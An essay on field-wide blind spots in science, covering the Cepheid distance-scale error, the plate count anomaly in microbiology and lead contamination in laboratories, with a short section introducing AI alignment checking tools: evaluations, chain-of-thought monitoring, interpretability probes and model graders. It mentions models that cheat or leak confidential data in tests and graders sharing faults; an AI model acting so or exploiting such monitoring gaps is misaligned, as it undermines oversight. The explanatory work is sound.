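# Field-wide blind spots in science, how they were found, and candidates in AI alignment

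## What a field-wide blind spot is, and a first case from astronomy

A field-wide blind spot is something that affects a science's results but that the whole field misses because its members all share the same tool or assumption. In most sciences, nearly everyone produces their evidence with a standard tool, which may be an instrument, a material or a procedure. If that tool cannot show a variable that affects the result, or holds it at one value everywhere, the variable stays hidden. Replication gives little protection, because a second laboratory with the same tool will usually get the same answer, and the agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is. Historians know only the blind spots that somebody eventually found, some of which lasted for decades.

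A signal is an observation that revealed, or could have revealed, that a variable was hidden, such as a number that doesn't fit or a search that keeps failing. An independent method, which measures the same thing without relying on the standard tool's assumptions, can also reveal the gap. The history of astronomers' distance measurements between 1918 and 1952 includes all of these elements, and one line of algebra gives the size of the mistake.

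### Stars as a measure of distance

A Cepheid is a star that brightens and dims on a regular cycle, typically over days or weeks. Henrietta Leavitt, of the Harvard Observatory, studied such stars on photographic plates of the Small Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy close to the Milky Way. Leavitt and Pickering (1912), in *Periods of 25 Variable Stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud*, reported that the brighter stars had longer periods. All the stars in the Cloud are practically the same distance from Earth, so the ones that look brighter really are brighter, and a Cepheid's period therefore indicates its true brightness. An astronomer who finds a Cepheid in a remote system can time its cycle, infer its true brightness, and work out its distance by comparing that with how bright it looks.

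Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, a scale that runs backwards (a smaller number means a brighter star) and on which five magnitudes make a factor of 100 in light. The apparent magnitude, m, is how bright a star looks. The absolute magnitude, M, is how bright it would look from a distance of 10 parsecs, a parsec being about 3.26 light-years. The distance d then follows from

m − M = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs)

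The astronomer measures m from the photographic plate and infers M from the star's period. If the star is actually 1.5 magnitudes brighter than the astronomer believes, the true M is lower by 1.5, so m − M is higher by 1.5 and the logarithm of the distance is higher by 0.3. The true distance is therefore larger by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. (Without logarithms, 1.5 magnitudes is a factor of about four in light, and light weakens with the square of the distance, so the star must be twice as far away to look equally bright.) The factor is the same for every galaxy, so comparing remote galaxies with one another would never expose the mistake.

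Leavitt's stars fixed the shape of the relation but not its zero point, which required finding the absolute magnitude of at least a few Cepheids by other means. *The Period-Luminosity Relation of the Cepheids* (Baade, 1956), a lecture by the astronomer who eventually found the error, describes how this was done. Ejnar Hertzsprung made the first calibration in 1913 from the slow drift of 13 Cepheids across the sky, since a more distant star appears to drift less. His result put the Small Magellanic Cloud 33,000 light-years away (the modern figure is around 200,000), which was by far the largest distance anyone had then determined for an individual object.

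In 1918, Harlow Shapley wanted to find the distances of globular clusters, the dense balls of stars that surround the Milky Way. These clusters contain many variable stars with periods of less than a day, which astronomers called cluster-type variables and now call RR Lyrae stars. Nobody could yet measure their absolute magnitude directly. But a few clusters also contained stars that looked like ordinary Cepheids with longer periods, including five in ω Centauri. Shapley took these to be the same kind of star as Leavitt's, fitted them to her curve, and used them to extend it to the cluster-type variables. The step seemed straightforward, and Baade recalled that "nobody protested it". Astronomers used the extended curve for the next thirty years.

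A Cepheid in a globular cluster is about 1.5 magnitudes fainter than one of Leavitt's Cepheids with the same period. The hidden variable was the kind of star, and measuring only period and apparent brightness did not reveal it. Leavitt's data were not at fault. *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt* (Breuval, Huang and Riess, 2025) re-examined the same 25 stars using modern surveys and found that all are classical Cepheids, the brighter kind. For all but six of them, Leavitt's periods agree with the modern ones to about a hundredth of a day on average.

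### A universe younger than the Earth

The error affected work well outside the study of variable stars. Hubble (1929), in *A Relation Between Distance and Radial Velocity Among Extra-Galactic Nebulae*, compared the distances and velocities of 24 galaxies and found that the more distant ones recede faster. He got 465 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a million parsecs) when he treated the galaxies singly and 513 when he grouped them, and he settled on 500 as a round number. He wrote that the numerical values depended on the zero point of the Cepheid relation and that his other criteria merely checked the order of the distances.

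An expansion rate implies an age. A megaparsec is about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ kilometres, so a galaxy moving at a steady 500 kilometres per second would take about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 2 billion years, to cover it. A galaxy twice as far away moves twice as fast and would have taken the same time, so everything would have been in one place 2 billion years ago. But by 1931, radioactive dating of rocks was already giving the Earth an age of 2 to 3 billion years, as *The Hubble Constant* (Tully, 2023) recounts.

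At the start of the 1930s, the discrepancy could perhaps be explained by uncertainty on both sides, since the ranges touched, but that explanation became harder to defend. Gravity slows the expansion of the universe, so the expansion was faster in the past, which put the universe's age below 2 billion years. In the simple model that Albert Einstein and Willem de Sitter proposed in 1932, it was only 1.2 billion. Meanwhile, estimates of the age of rocks were rising. Time magazine reported that the geologist Arthur Holmes regarded 2 billion years as a conservative minimum for the Earth's age and thought about 3.35 billion more likely.

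Cosmologists knew about the conflict and took it seriously. *Testing General Relativity on the Largest Scales in the Years 1915-1955* (2022) quotes a 1945 review in which Einstein called the mineral dates reliable and accepted that a universe younger than the Earth's crust would disprove the theory. But cosmologists mostly tried to resolve the conflict by changing the theory. According to *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014), the "age paradox" was the main reason anyone kept the cosmological constant, an extra term in Einstein's equations that can stretch the age of a model universe. The paradox was also one motive for the steady-state theory of 1948, in which Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed that the universe had no beginning and that new matter appears continually as space expands. According to the same history, no one thought Hubble's value could be seriously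 wrong until 1952. That may be a little too strong, because Tully notes that Jan Oort stressed the uncertainty and favoured a lower figure, but few people seem to have looked for an error in the stars used to measure distances.

### Why the checks agreed

Astronomers tested the Cepheid curve repeatedly, and it passed because of a coincidence that one can reconstruct from Baade's lecture. Hertzsprung's zero point was about 1.5 magnitudes too faint. It was hard to measure because classical Cepheids drift so little across the sky that the measurement errors are almost as large as the motion, and because they are concentrated in the plane of the Milky Way, where dust dims them. But a curve 1.5 magnitudes too faint for classical Cepheids was about right for the fainter kind in globular clusters, so Shapley's extension of the curve gave nearly correct magnitudes for these cluster-type variables.

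In 1933, two Harvard astronomers, Bok and Boyd, measured the luminosity of cluster-type variables from the stars' motions, and the result closely matched the curve. Wilson (1939), in *The Zero Point of the Period-Luminosity Curve*, tested both cluster-type variables and Cepheids. A sample of 55 cluster-type variables required no correction, and 157 Cepheids, compared with Hertzsprung's 13, required one of only 0.14 magnitudes, which was less than the stated uncertainty. The cluster-type variables tested the part of the curve that was sound, while the Cepheid work repeated Hertzsprung's kind of measurement, with the same tiny motions and the same trouble with dust. Neither result tested whether the two parts of the curve belonged together, but Baade thought the agreement greatly strengthened everyone's faith in it.

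The French astronomer Henri Mineur came closest. In 1945 he calculated separate zero points for the two groups, and they disagreed. He shared the general belief that the stars were all of one kind and followed a single relation, so he treated the disagreement as noise and took the average. He went back and treated the difference as real only after Baade's announcement. Baade added that Mineur's original figure was partly luck, because a more plausible value for the Sun's motion reduces the correction for the Cepheids from 1.54 magnitudes to 0.92.

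Another sign of the error came in 1931, when Hubble examined the globular clusters of the Andromeda nebula, the nearest large galaxy. The brightest were about 1.5 magnitudes fainter than the brightest around the Milky Way, a difference that matches the size of the error. Baade remembered arguing about it with Hubble on cloudy winter nights on Mount Wilson, in California. Baade suspected a flaw in one of the distance determinations, while Hubble thought that the clusters of two galaxies might simply differ. They stopped discussing it because neither had a convincing explanation. Baade complained of later reviewers who wrote as if the mismatch had already called for a new zero point. His complaint was fair, because moving a single curve up or down shifts the clusters of both galaxies together and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the mismatch made sense only to someone who already suspected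 two curves.

Harvard observers repeatedly searched the Magellanic Clouds for cluster-type variables without finding any. van den Bergh (2003), in *Baade, Shapley, and the Doubling of the Universe*, points out that Shapley himself later attributed this failure to the larger distance. Three years before Hubble published his Cepheid distance to Andromeda, Ernst Öpik had estimated the distance independently from the galaxy's internal motions, size and light. He got 450,000 parsecs, which is closer to the modern figure of 740,000 than Hubble's 285,000. But astronomers in the 1920s had decent reasons to prefer the Cepheids, since Öpik had to assume that Andromeda gives out as much light for its mass as the Sun does. Tully counts later versions of Öpik's method among those that have not survived.

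### What Baade failed to see

The idea of two curves came out of a different project. During the Second World War blackout of Los Angeles, Baade photographed the centre of the Andromeda nebula using the 100-inch telescope on Mount Wilson and red-sensitive plates. He was able to pick out individual stars there for the first time, and he concluded that galaxies contain two populations. Population I stars are young and lie in the spiral arms, and the brightest are hot and blue. Population II stars are old and fill the central regions and the globular clusters, and the brightest are red.

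Leavitt's Cepheids belonged to population I and those in globular clusters to population II. Since the two populations were in different physical states, Baade saw no reason to expect Cepheids from each with the same period to be equally bright. This also explained the old puzzle of the globular clusters. Astronomers had measured Andromeda with one kind of Cepheid and the Milky Way's clusters with the other, so an error in either would appear as a mismatch between the two.

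To test this, he needed a galaxy in which he could see both kinds and a telescope that could reach the fainter kind. The 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain was nearly ready. If the accepted distance to Andromeda was right, the galaxy's cluster-type variables should have appeared at magnitude 22.4. That was a tenth of a magnitude within the telescope's limit, according to *The Size of the Universe* (1953), an account for general readers in the California Institute of Technology's *Engineering and Science*. Baade began observing in the autumn of 1950 but did not find the variables. At the limit of the plates he found only the brightest stars of population II, which are about 1.5 magnitudes brighter than cluster-type variables.

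Failing to see something is weak evidence unless one knows that the instrument would have detected it. Baade could check what he was seeing, because whenever an exposure was long enough to show these bright population II stars, any globular clusters in the same field also began to break up into separate stars. The bright stars were therefore the counterparts of the brightest stars in clusters, and the cluster-type variables had to be 1.5 magnitudes fainter, at 23.9. With M close to zero for these variables, the distance formula gives about 300,000 parsecs for a difference m − M of 22.4, and about 600,000 for 23.9.

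This showed that the two kinds of Cepheid differed, but not which calibration was wrong. Baade attributed the error to the calibration of the classical Cepheids, because the cluster-type variables have larger motions and mostly lie away from the dust. Work by his student Allan Sandage on the cluster Messier 3 supported this conclusion.

Baade presented the result at the International Astronomical Union's meeting in Rome in September 1952. Immediately afterwards, David Thackeray of the Radcliffe Observatory in Pretoria reported that he and Adriaan Wesselink had just found cluster-type variables in a globular cluster of the Small Magellanic Cloud. The variables were close to magnitude 19, fainter than the 17.3 predicted by the old curve. This evidence came from a different galaxy and a different telescope, and it relied on variables that were visible on the plates, whereas Baade's relied on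 their absence.

The estimated distances of other galaxies doubled. Their speeds, which astronomers read from the spectrum, did not change, so the estimated expansion rate fell by about half. *Doubling the age and size of the universe* (Thackeray, 2020), written by David Thackeray's son, gives the new rate as 280. The estimated age of the universe rose to at least 3.6 billion years. This reduced the conflict with the age of the Earth but did not end it, since geologists had dated the Earth to 4.55 billion years by the mid-1950s. Later corrections brought the expansion rate down to between about 67 and 75. One came from the discovery that some of the "brightest stars" astronomers had used for the more remote galaxies were glowing clouds of gas. The confusion of two kinds of star therefore accounts for a factor of two in a total correction of about seven.

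### Four ways to hide a variable

Tools can hide variables in at least four ways. One is that a tool may detect only part of a population. A dish of nutrient jelly shows a microbiologist only the microbes that grow on that jelly. Similarly, the 100-inch telescope could detect the bright Cepheids in Andromeda but not the faint variable stars that would have shown the Cepheids to be a separate kind. Another is that a tool's control may be contaminated. Chemists often set their zero with a sample that should contain none of the substance they are measuring. If the substance has got into that sample from the air or the glassware, the zero is wrong, and so is every reading based on it.

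A tool may also fix the variable at one value everywhere. If all laboratories keep their mice at the same temperature, comparing laboratories can't reveal how temperature affects mice. Or the analysis may assume the wrong noise. Every statistical test assumes something about how data fluctuate when there is no effect, and if that assumption is wrong, researchers will mistake fluctuations for findings. These kinds of blind spot are not sharply separated, and a real case may involve more than one.

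Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of shared theories, model solutions and standards that determines which problems are worth solving and what counts as solving them. An anomaly is a result that violates the paradigm's expectations. Scientists usually set anomalies aside or explain them away, and Kuhn thought this mostly reasonable, since a field that abandoned its paradigm over every anomaly would make no progress. A crisis follows only when anomalies accumulate or challenge something central, and it sometimes leads to a new paradigm. Kuhn also remarked that choosing an apparatus and a way of using it involves an assumption about what sorts of circumstances will arise. Field-wide blind spots mostly come from assumptions of this kind. The age paradox was an anomaly in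 Kuhn's sense, and cosmologists treated it as a possible threat to their theory of an expanding universe. Baade's correction replaced a calibration and left the theory intact.

A field-wide blind spot differs from fraud, ordinary error and acknowledged uncertainty. Fraud requires somebody who knows the truth and conceals it, and in the Cepheid case nobody did. Ordinary error is error that scientists expect and allow for. Shapley (1918) thought that good measurements of apparent brightness would bring the probable error in a Cepheid's distance below 15 per cent. That was a sensible estimate of the scatter he knew about, but however carefully he treated the scatter, he would not have found a factor of two from a source he had not considered. Once a field has named a variable, people can work on the uncertainty it causes. For instance, astronomers now suspect that a Cepheid's brightness may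 depend on its chemical composition, and *The Cepheid Extragalactic Distance Scale* (2023) lists this among the matters to settle.

With a blind spot, the field has asked a question and has an answer that other people build on. The answer is often precise and backed by several confirmations. A question that nobody has asked is also different from a blind spot, because there is no answer to rely on.

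### Language models and the tools for checking them

AI alignment, a much younger field, is the work of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, and checking that it does. Most of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model is a program that continues text using a neural network, which is a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

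Developers first train the network on an enormous quantity of text. The program predicts the next word or piece of a word, compares the prediction with the actual next one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can write fluently and has absorbed much of the text's content. Developers then train it to be useful, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many models also learn to use tools, so they can search the web, run code or change files over a long task.

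Nobody writes down the rules the finished model will follow, and nobody can yet simply read them off the weights. Training rewards what the scoring procedure can detect, which may differ slightly from what the developers wanted. They therefore have to examine the model after training to find out how it behaves, mainly using four tools.

The most familiar is the behavioural test, or evaluation, in which developers stage a situation to see what a model can do or tends to do, so that they can predict its behaviour in use. A tester might invent a company, give the model access to the company's files, and see whether it leaks something confidential. The result shows only what the model did in the test, so any conclusion about real use is an inference.

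Developers can also read a model's reasoning. Many models write out text, called a chain of thought, while working towards an answer, and a person or another program can check it for warning signs such as a plan to cheat. Researchers use the term "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning text, actions or other traces.

Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, and look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful. They often use a probe, a simple classifier they train to predict one property from that activity, such as whether the model is processing a true or false statement.

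The fourth tool is the model grader, an AI model that scores another model's output. Models produce far more text than people could read, so developers use graders for much of the scoring. Graders score many evaluations and provide some of the scores that training depends on.

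## Culture plates and the microbes that did not grow on them

Baade's 100-inch telescope could not detect the faint stars that would have exposed the mistake in the distance scale, but microbiologists could see with a microscope what their standard tool, the culture plate, missed. For about a century, most of the microbes in soil, lakes and the sea did not grow on the plate, and a microscope showed far more cells in the same sample than the plate did. Several people counted both and published the discrepancy, but it took much longer to work out what the extra cells were.

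### From colonies to living cells

Many unrelated bacteria look alike under a microscope, as tiny rods or spheres. In 1881 Robert Koch, the German physician who soon afterwards identified the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera, introduced a way to separate and count them. The bacteriologist dilutes a sample, mixes a measured volume with warm liquid gelatin containing meat broth or similar food, and pours it onto a plate. The gelatin sets and holds each cell in place. A cell that can grow there divides repeatedly until its descendants form a visible spot called a colony. Agar, a seaweed extract that Fannie Hesse suggested, later replaced gelatin because it stays solid at body temperature, and Julius Petri added the covered glass dish in 1887.

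A well-separated colony usually contains the descendants of a single cell, so a physician can pick it off, grow it further and test whether it causes a disease. Counting the colonies also gives an estimate of how many cells in the sample could grow on the plate. If half a millilitre of a hundredfold dilution produces 80 colonies, each millilitre of the original sample held 80 ÷ 0.5 × 100 = 16,000 cells capable of forming a colony under those conditions. People often left out that qualification. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *A Thumbnail History of Heterotrophic Plate Count (HPC) Methodology in the United States* lists "total plate count" and "total viable plate count" among the names the procedure has had over 100 years.

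In *Zur Methodik der Bakterienzählung* ("On the Method of Counting Bacteria", 1898), Heinrich Winterberg, a physician in Vienna, set out three assumptions behind using colony counts to estimate the number of living cells: every cell gives rise to one colony, every living cell grows under the conditions the experimenter has chosen, and the experimenter can see and count all the colonies. He was fairly satisfied with the third, since bacteriologists had begun to count colonies under a microscope, but he saw that the second was almost impossible to test. Bacteriologists usually took a bacterium to be alive if it multiplied and formed a colony, so a cell that formed none counted as dead and could not be evidence against the method.

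### What grows on a plate

Whether a cell forms a colony depends first on the food. Winterberg pointed out that for every cell to grow, the conditions would have to be ideal for every species on the plate, which is impossible with a mixture of species. He cited an 1891 test in which adding a little soda to the gelatin more than doubled the number of colonies from the same drinking water, and adding twice as much soda raised it more than sixfold.

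Rich food stops some species from growing at all. The microbiologist Gest gives examples in his essay *The Modern Myth of “Unculturable” Bacteria*. *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that thrives in heat, grows well in a solution with 0.1 or 0.33 per cent of a common food mixture but not in one with 1 per cent. In the 1890s Sergei Winogradsky was trying to isolate soil bacteria that live by oxidising ammonia, which other investigators had repeatedly failed to recover from gelatin plates. He left out the ingredients of his liquid medium one at a time, and the bacteria began oxidising ammonia only when he left out the organic matter. He eventually isolated them on silica jelly.

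Some species also grow too slowly to be counted. A colony becomes visible at roughly a million cells, which takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A species that doubles every half-hour reaches that size in 10 hours, while one that doubles once a day needs almost three weeks. A bacteriologist who counts colonies after a few days will miss the slow species, and by then the fast growers may have covered the plate.

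The method deliberately separates cells, but this also cuts each one off from substances its neighbours release. Around 1910, Frederick Twort grew the bacterium behind a tuberculosis-like disease of cattle by adding an extract of another, dead bacterium. Every writer on the subject had said the cattle bacterium could not grow outside an animal. The essential ingredient in the extract turned out to be a form of vitamin K. *The phenomenon of microbial uncultivability* (Epstein, 2013) describes a more general remedy. Researchers sealed microbes in a chamber between membranes with pores too fine for cells to pass through. They kept the chamber in surroundings like those the microbes came from, so that natural chemicals could diffuse in, and got about 300 times as many colonies as in Petri dishes.

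Missing nutrients cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a few of the microbes from such chambers later grew on ordinary plates. Slava Epstein, a microbiologist at Northeastern University, suspects that many cells are dormant and wake at random. In one experiment, researchers kept single marine cells on a conventional medium for a year and a half. Some cells took between 45 and 175 days to show growth, but most of these were not slow growers, because they needed no more than 24 hours to show growth again after the researchers moved them to fresh medium.

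### The count that did not match

Winterberg wanted to check the plates against a method that did not share their faults, so he counted bacteria under a microscope in the chamber that doctors used for counting blood cells, a glass slide with a shallow well of known depth over an engraved grid. In his first comparisons, the plate counts were 23 to 94 per cent lower than the chamber counts. He noted that the errors in plate counting all lower the count, so they add up and never cancel. Clumped cells produce one colony, neighbouring colonies merge, some cells are not suited to the food, and a little liquid always stays behind in the tube.

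A microscope also counts dead cells, but these did not explain the gap in the cultures Winterberg tested. He used bacteria that swim, because a swimming cell is alive. In a culture where almost every cell was moving, the microscope count was 3.67 million cells per millilitre of the diluted culture and the plate count was 1.11 million, a shortfall of 70 per cent. Crowding on the plate explained a good part of this. When Winterberg spread the same volume over five plates instead of one, the total rose to 2.12 million and the shortfall fell to 42 per cent.

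Epstein (2009), in *Uncultivated Microorganisms*, fairly counts Winterberg's observation among the earliest steps towards the plate count anomaly, but the experiments were narrower than this suggests. Winterberg used pure cultures of species that bacteriologists already grew on plates, so the cells that failed to form colonies cannot have been unknown organisms. He also diluted the cultures with distilled water, which may have killed some of the cells before they reached the plate. Martin Ficker of Leipzig, whose article comes directly before Winterberg's in the *Zeitschrift für Hygiene und Infectionskrankheiten*, found that distilled water quickly kills cholera bacteria and thought it had very probably distorted quite a few germ counts.

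Winterberg reasoned that if plate counts were this inaccurate for pure cultures, mixtures had to be even more complicated, and he called plate counting "illusory" as a measure of quantity. But he recommended keeping it for practical work, because in a sample of real water nobody could tell which cells under the microscope were alive, or even reliably distinguish cells from specks of dirt.

In 1911 J. Amann found that cells that did not grow on culture plates outnumbered those that did by almost 150 to one. Razumov compared microscope counts with plate counts of natural waters in 1932 and found that they differed by several orders of magnitude in water with low or moderate nutrient levels. According to *Cultivating marine bacteria under laboratory conditions*, Jannasch and Jones reported a similar difference for seawater in 1959.

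James Staley and Allan Konopka named the mismatch the "great plate count anomaly" in a 1985 review. BioNumbers' *Percent of microbial species that have been cultured* quotes a passage reporting that plates recovered at most 1 per cent of the cells from waters with low to moderate nutrients, but approached 80 to 90 per cent in nutrient-rich waters. Clumping and clumsy handling should cause losses in all waters, so they do not easily explain the contrast. Plates did best where the water was most like the food on the plate. But the contrast does not rule out dead cells, since microbes in nutrient-poor water might starve more often.

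### Why the gap lasted

*From cultured to uncultured genome sequences* attributes the delay to scientists largely losing sight of the early studies. That is probably part of the reason, but people kept rediscovering the mismatch, and each time they could explain it away by assuming that the cells that did not grow were dead. Winterberg's swimming bacteria were evidence against this only for fresh laboratory cultures. *The dormant blood microbiome in chronic, inflammatory diseases* lists four possible reasons for a missing colony, all of which look the same on the plate: the cell may be unable to grow on the medium, the medium may have killed it, it may have been dead already, or it may be dormant.

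The plates also did most of what their users wanted. Many disease germs come from the warm, nutrient-rich human body and grow readily on rich jelly, so the method worked very well for physicians. An engineer can still judge a water filter from colony counts that are far too low, as long as the counts before and after filtering are too low by about the same factor.

*Petri dish versus Winogradsky column* (Grote, 2017) offers a historian's explanation, contrasting the Petri dish with a container of mud in which a whole community of microbes lives together. Purity was an influential ideal in twentieth-century microbiology, and the Petri dish embodied it. Microbiologists who began every investigation with a pure culture had nothing to investigate when a cell would not grow.

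Specialists knew how small a share of cells grew on plates, but few of them drew a conclusion from it. Rappé and Giovannoni (2003), in *The Uncultured Microbial Majority*, recall that uncultured diversity was still a relatively minor issue among microbiologists in 1985. Someone who accepted that most cells did not grow could still suppose that they belonged to much the same species as the cells that did. Neither a plate nor an ordinary microscope could show which species the missing cells belonged to.

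### Identifying microbes without growing them

Fluorescent dyes removed one of Winterberg's difficulties by making cells easier to distinguish from specks of dirt. The microscopist stains a water sample with a dye that binds to DNA and RNA, draws the water through a fine filter and illuminates the filter, and the cells glow against a dark background. The method became routine in the 1970s, although *Zählung von Wasserbakterien auf Membranfiltern mittels Fluoreszenzmikroskopie* (Deufel, 1959) had already described counting water bacteria on filters by fluorescence. The dyes made it much harder to blame the discrepancy on dirt, but a glowing cell might still be dead, and the dye did not show its species.

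Genetics made it possible to identify the microbes that did not grow. Every cell contains ribosomes, the particles that build proteins, and every ribosome contains RNA whose sequence of chemical letters changes very slowly over the generations. In general, the more the sequences of two organisms differ, the longer ago their lineages separated. Carl Woese used these differences to classify microbes. In 1977 he and George Fox showed that some microbes everyone had taken for bacteria, now called archaea, form a separate branch of life. But Woese's family tree of the bacteria still relied on species that somebody had managed to grow.

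From 1985, a group led by Norman Pace made it possible to identify microbes without growing them. Researchers break open the cells in a sample of soil or seawater, extract the DNA, and copy the gene for ribosomal RNA from whatever organisms are present. They then read the copies and place each sequence on the family tree. To make the copies, laboratories came to rely on primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to a matching stretch of the gene and mark where the copying starts.

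The number of known bacterial phyla, or major groups, rose quickly. In 1987 Woese recognised 11, which later counts give as 12 because they split one of them. (A phylum is a very broad group; all the vertebrates make up only part of one.) Later reviews raised the number to about 36, and Rappé and Giovannoni's analysis found about 52. Biologists knew half of these, 26, only from gene sequences, because no member was in culture. By November 2002, the public database GenBank held roughly 29,500 sequences of this gene from environmental samples, twice as many as from cultured microbes.

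DNA can outlast the cell it came from, so a sequence does not prove that the cell was alive. But a lineage that is common throughout the oceans must be reproducing somewhere. One such lineage is a group of marine bacteria called SAR11. Researchers first cultured it in 2002, using natural seawater and diluting the samples so much that fast-growing species could not crowd it out. Evidence like this ruled out the idea that the missing cells were mostly dead members of familiar species.

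### What the primers missed

The new tool could also miss microbes, because a primer attaches only where the gene matches it, and researchers had designed their primers from known sequences. In 2015 Christopher Brown and colleagues described a group of bacteria that, by their estimate, makes up more than 15 per cent of the bacterial domain. They found it by sequencing random fragments of DNA from groundwater, an approach called shotgun metagenomics, which needs no primers. In many of these bacteria the ribosomal RNA gene contains extra stretches of DNA or does not match the usual primers, so standard surveys had missed them.

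In *High proportions of bacteria and archaea across most biomes remain uncultured*, Steen, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2019) estimated how much this matters by comparing 4,743 primer-based data sets with 1,504 primer-free ones. The share of bacteria from cultured species was about 1.8 times as large in the primer-based data, and the share from wholly uncultured phyla was about half as large. The two sets of data came from different studies, so these ratios are rough. Still, the primer-based method, which had revealed the culture plate's bias, had a weaker version of it, probably because so many of the known sequences had come from cultures.

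*Under-detection of endospore-forming Firmicutes in metagenomic data* reports that primer-free sequencing, too, misses some of the bacteria that can form tough, dormant spores. Gest cites 2007 work by Donachie, Foster and Brown in which traditional cultures revealed organisms that molecular methods had not detected.

### The argument over one per cent

Staley and Konopka's figure for certain kinds of water gradually became a general rule. Carini (2019), in *A “Cultural” Renaissance*, describes a widespread notion that more than 99 per cent of bacteria are unculturable. Gest objected to the word "unculturable" because it implies that nobody will ever grow the organism, which nobody can know. He also argued that failure on "standard media" proves little, since many well-known species would fail on them too. In his subtitle, he called the idea a scotoma, the medical term for a blind spot, because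 he thought molecular biologists had forgotten decades of work on what difficult bacteria need. He allowed that a few highly dependent bacteria may never grow alone, and proposed calling the rest "as-yet-uncultured".

Gest was right about the word, and later writers on both sides of the argument have mostly agreed with him. He was less convincing when he played down the need for molecular methods. Gene sequences revealed SAR11 long before anyone grew it, and without them nobody would have known to try growing it.

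In *High proportions of bacteria are culturable across major biomes* (2019), Adam Martiny of the University of California, Irvine, challenged the 1 per cent figure. He separated three claims that people tend to confuse: that 1 per cent of cells can be cultured, that 1 per cent of kinds can, and that 1 per cent will grow on a standard plate. He compared ribosomal gene sequences from 40 samples with those of cultured strains, taking a match of 97 per cent or more as a sign that an organism was culturable. He concluded that many, perhaps most, of the abundant lineages were already in culture.

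Steen and colleagues replied within months, objecting that Martiny's data were collected with primers, which inflate the share of cultured organisms. His matching software also ignored gaps, the places where one sequence has letters that the other lacks, so it overstated how similar sequences were. And a close match does not show that an organism will grow, since strains of one species can need different conditions. When they repeated the comparison with about 48,000 sequences from a primer-free method, only 6 per cent matched a cultured strain at more than 97 per cent. That collection counts each kind of organism once, however common it is, so the 6 per cent figure does not fully test a claim about abundant lineages. But in a large database that included nearly all published metagenomes, the share that matched was also low, ranging from 2 to 18 per cent.

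They agreed with Martiny that researchers should abandon the 1 per cent rule. In the studies they drew on, a median of 0.5 per cent of the cells counted under the microscope grew by standard techniques, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.025 to 4.3 per cent. In some studies, 70 per cent or more grew, with samples from places including the human gut, the surface of the seabed and lakes that had recently received volcanic ash.

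Part of the disagreement comes from counting cells in some cases and lineages in others. Very few cells may form colonies even when their lineage has a member in culture. When researchers put SAR11 cells into seawater medium, for example, only a tiny minority grew. *Top abundant deep ocean heterotrophic bacteria can be retrieved by cultivation* reported that plates recovered about 0.3 per cent of the cells from the sunlit layer of the ocean and 1.3 per cent from deeper water, yet the bacteria that grew included some of the most abundant in the deep ocean.

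Even the share of phyla with no cultured member depends on which lineages are counted as phyla. Fierer (2019) estimated it at nearly 40 per cent in an April blog post, *The Great Plate ‘Debate’*. That August, a paper he wrote with Steen and others stated that most bacterial phyla have no cultured member.

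## Lead contamination in the laboratories that measured lead

Chemists overestimate how much of a substance is in a sample when their own laboratories are contaminated with it, whereas bacteriologists who rely on culture plates count too few cells. For much of the twentieth century, lead was in the laboratories' air, pipes, glassware and bottled acids. It was also in the people whom physicians took to be free of unusual exposure, so physicians had no clean standard for judging how much lead in a human body was natural.

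### What a blank does

To analyse a sample, a chemist usually dissolves it in acid and moves it from one vessel to another, and each step may add a little of the substance being measured. To correct for this, the chemist runs a blank, which is the whole procedure with no sample, or with pure water in its place. Anything the instrument detects in the blank must have come from the procedure, so the chemist subtracts it from the reading for the real sample.

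Subtracting the blank does not remove contamination from a knife, a storage jar or the ship that collected the water, because that lead gets into the sample before the procedure begins and is therefore missing from the blank. A large blank also tends to vary from run to run, and a chemist cannot detect 1 unit of lead when the blank ranges between 90 and 110 units. If the "pure" water contains lead, a chemist who treats it as zero cannot measure anything cleaner than that water.

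An example with invented numbers shows how laboratories can agree on a wrong value. Suppose that fresh fish contains 1 unit of lead per gram. Three laboratories run proper blanks to correct for lead in their acids, but their knives, grinders and jars add about 400 units before the analysis starts. They report 390, 401 and 412 units. These results lie within 3 per cent of their average, so the value looks well established, but it is about 400 times too high. If a fourth, cleaner laboratory reports 2 units, its chemists will seem incompetent.

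The three laboratories measure about 1,200 units in the canned fish and conclude that canning triples the lead, when it really multiplies it by 800. They correctly find that the can adds about 800 units. Their error becomes a problem only when somebody asks whether the lead in fresh fish is natural.

Each laboratory's reading is the sum of three terms:

reading = true value + shared error + the laboratory's own error

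Averaging results from many laboratories shrinks the last term, because the laboratories' own errors partly cancel, but it does not reduce the error they share. The spread between laboratories also reflects only their own errors, so close agreement does not indicate how large the shared error is. The same would apply to AI models that check one another's work and have the same faults.

### Too much lead in a crystal

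In the late 1940s Clair Patterson was a graduate student at the University of Chicago. His supervisor, the chemist Harrison Brown, asked him and another student, George Tilton, to work out how to date rocks from zircons, tiny crystals that contain uranium but practically no lead when they form. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the lead that builds up reveals the crystal's age. For the commonest kind of uranium, the number of atoms follows

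lead-206 = uranium-238 × (e^(λt) − 1)

where t is the age and λ is about 0.155 per billion years. In a crystal a billion years old, there should be about 168 atoms of lead-206 for every 1,000 remaining atoms of uranium-238.

The students had to measure about a thousand times less lead than anyone had measured before. To test the method, Brown got them a piece of granite whose age was known from uranium ore that formed at the same time. Tilton measured the uranium in the granite's zircons, and they used that measurement and the age to calculate how much lead Patterson should find. In an oral history interview, *Clair C. Patterson* (1995), Patterson recalled that he kept finding too much.

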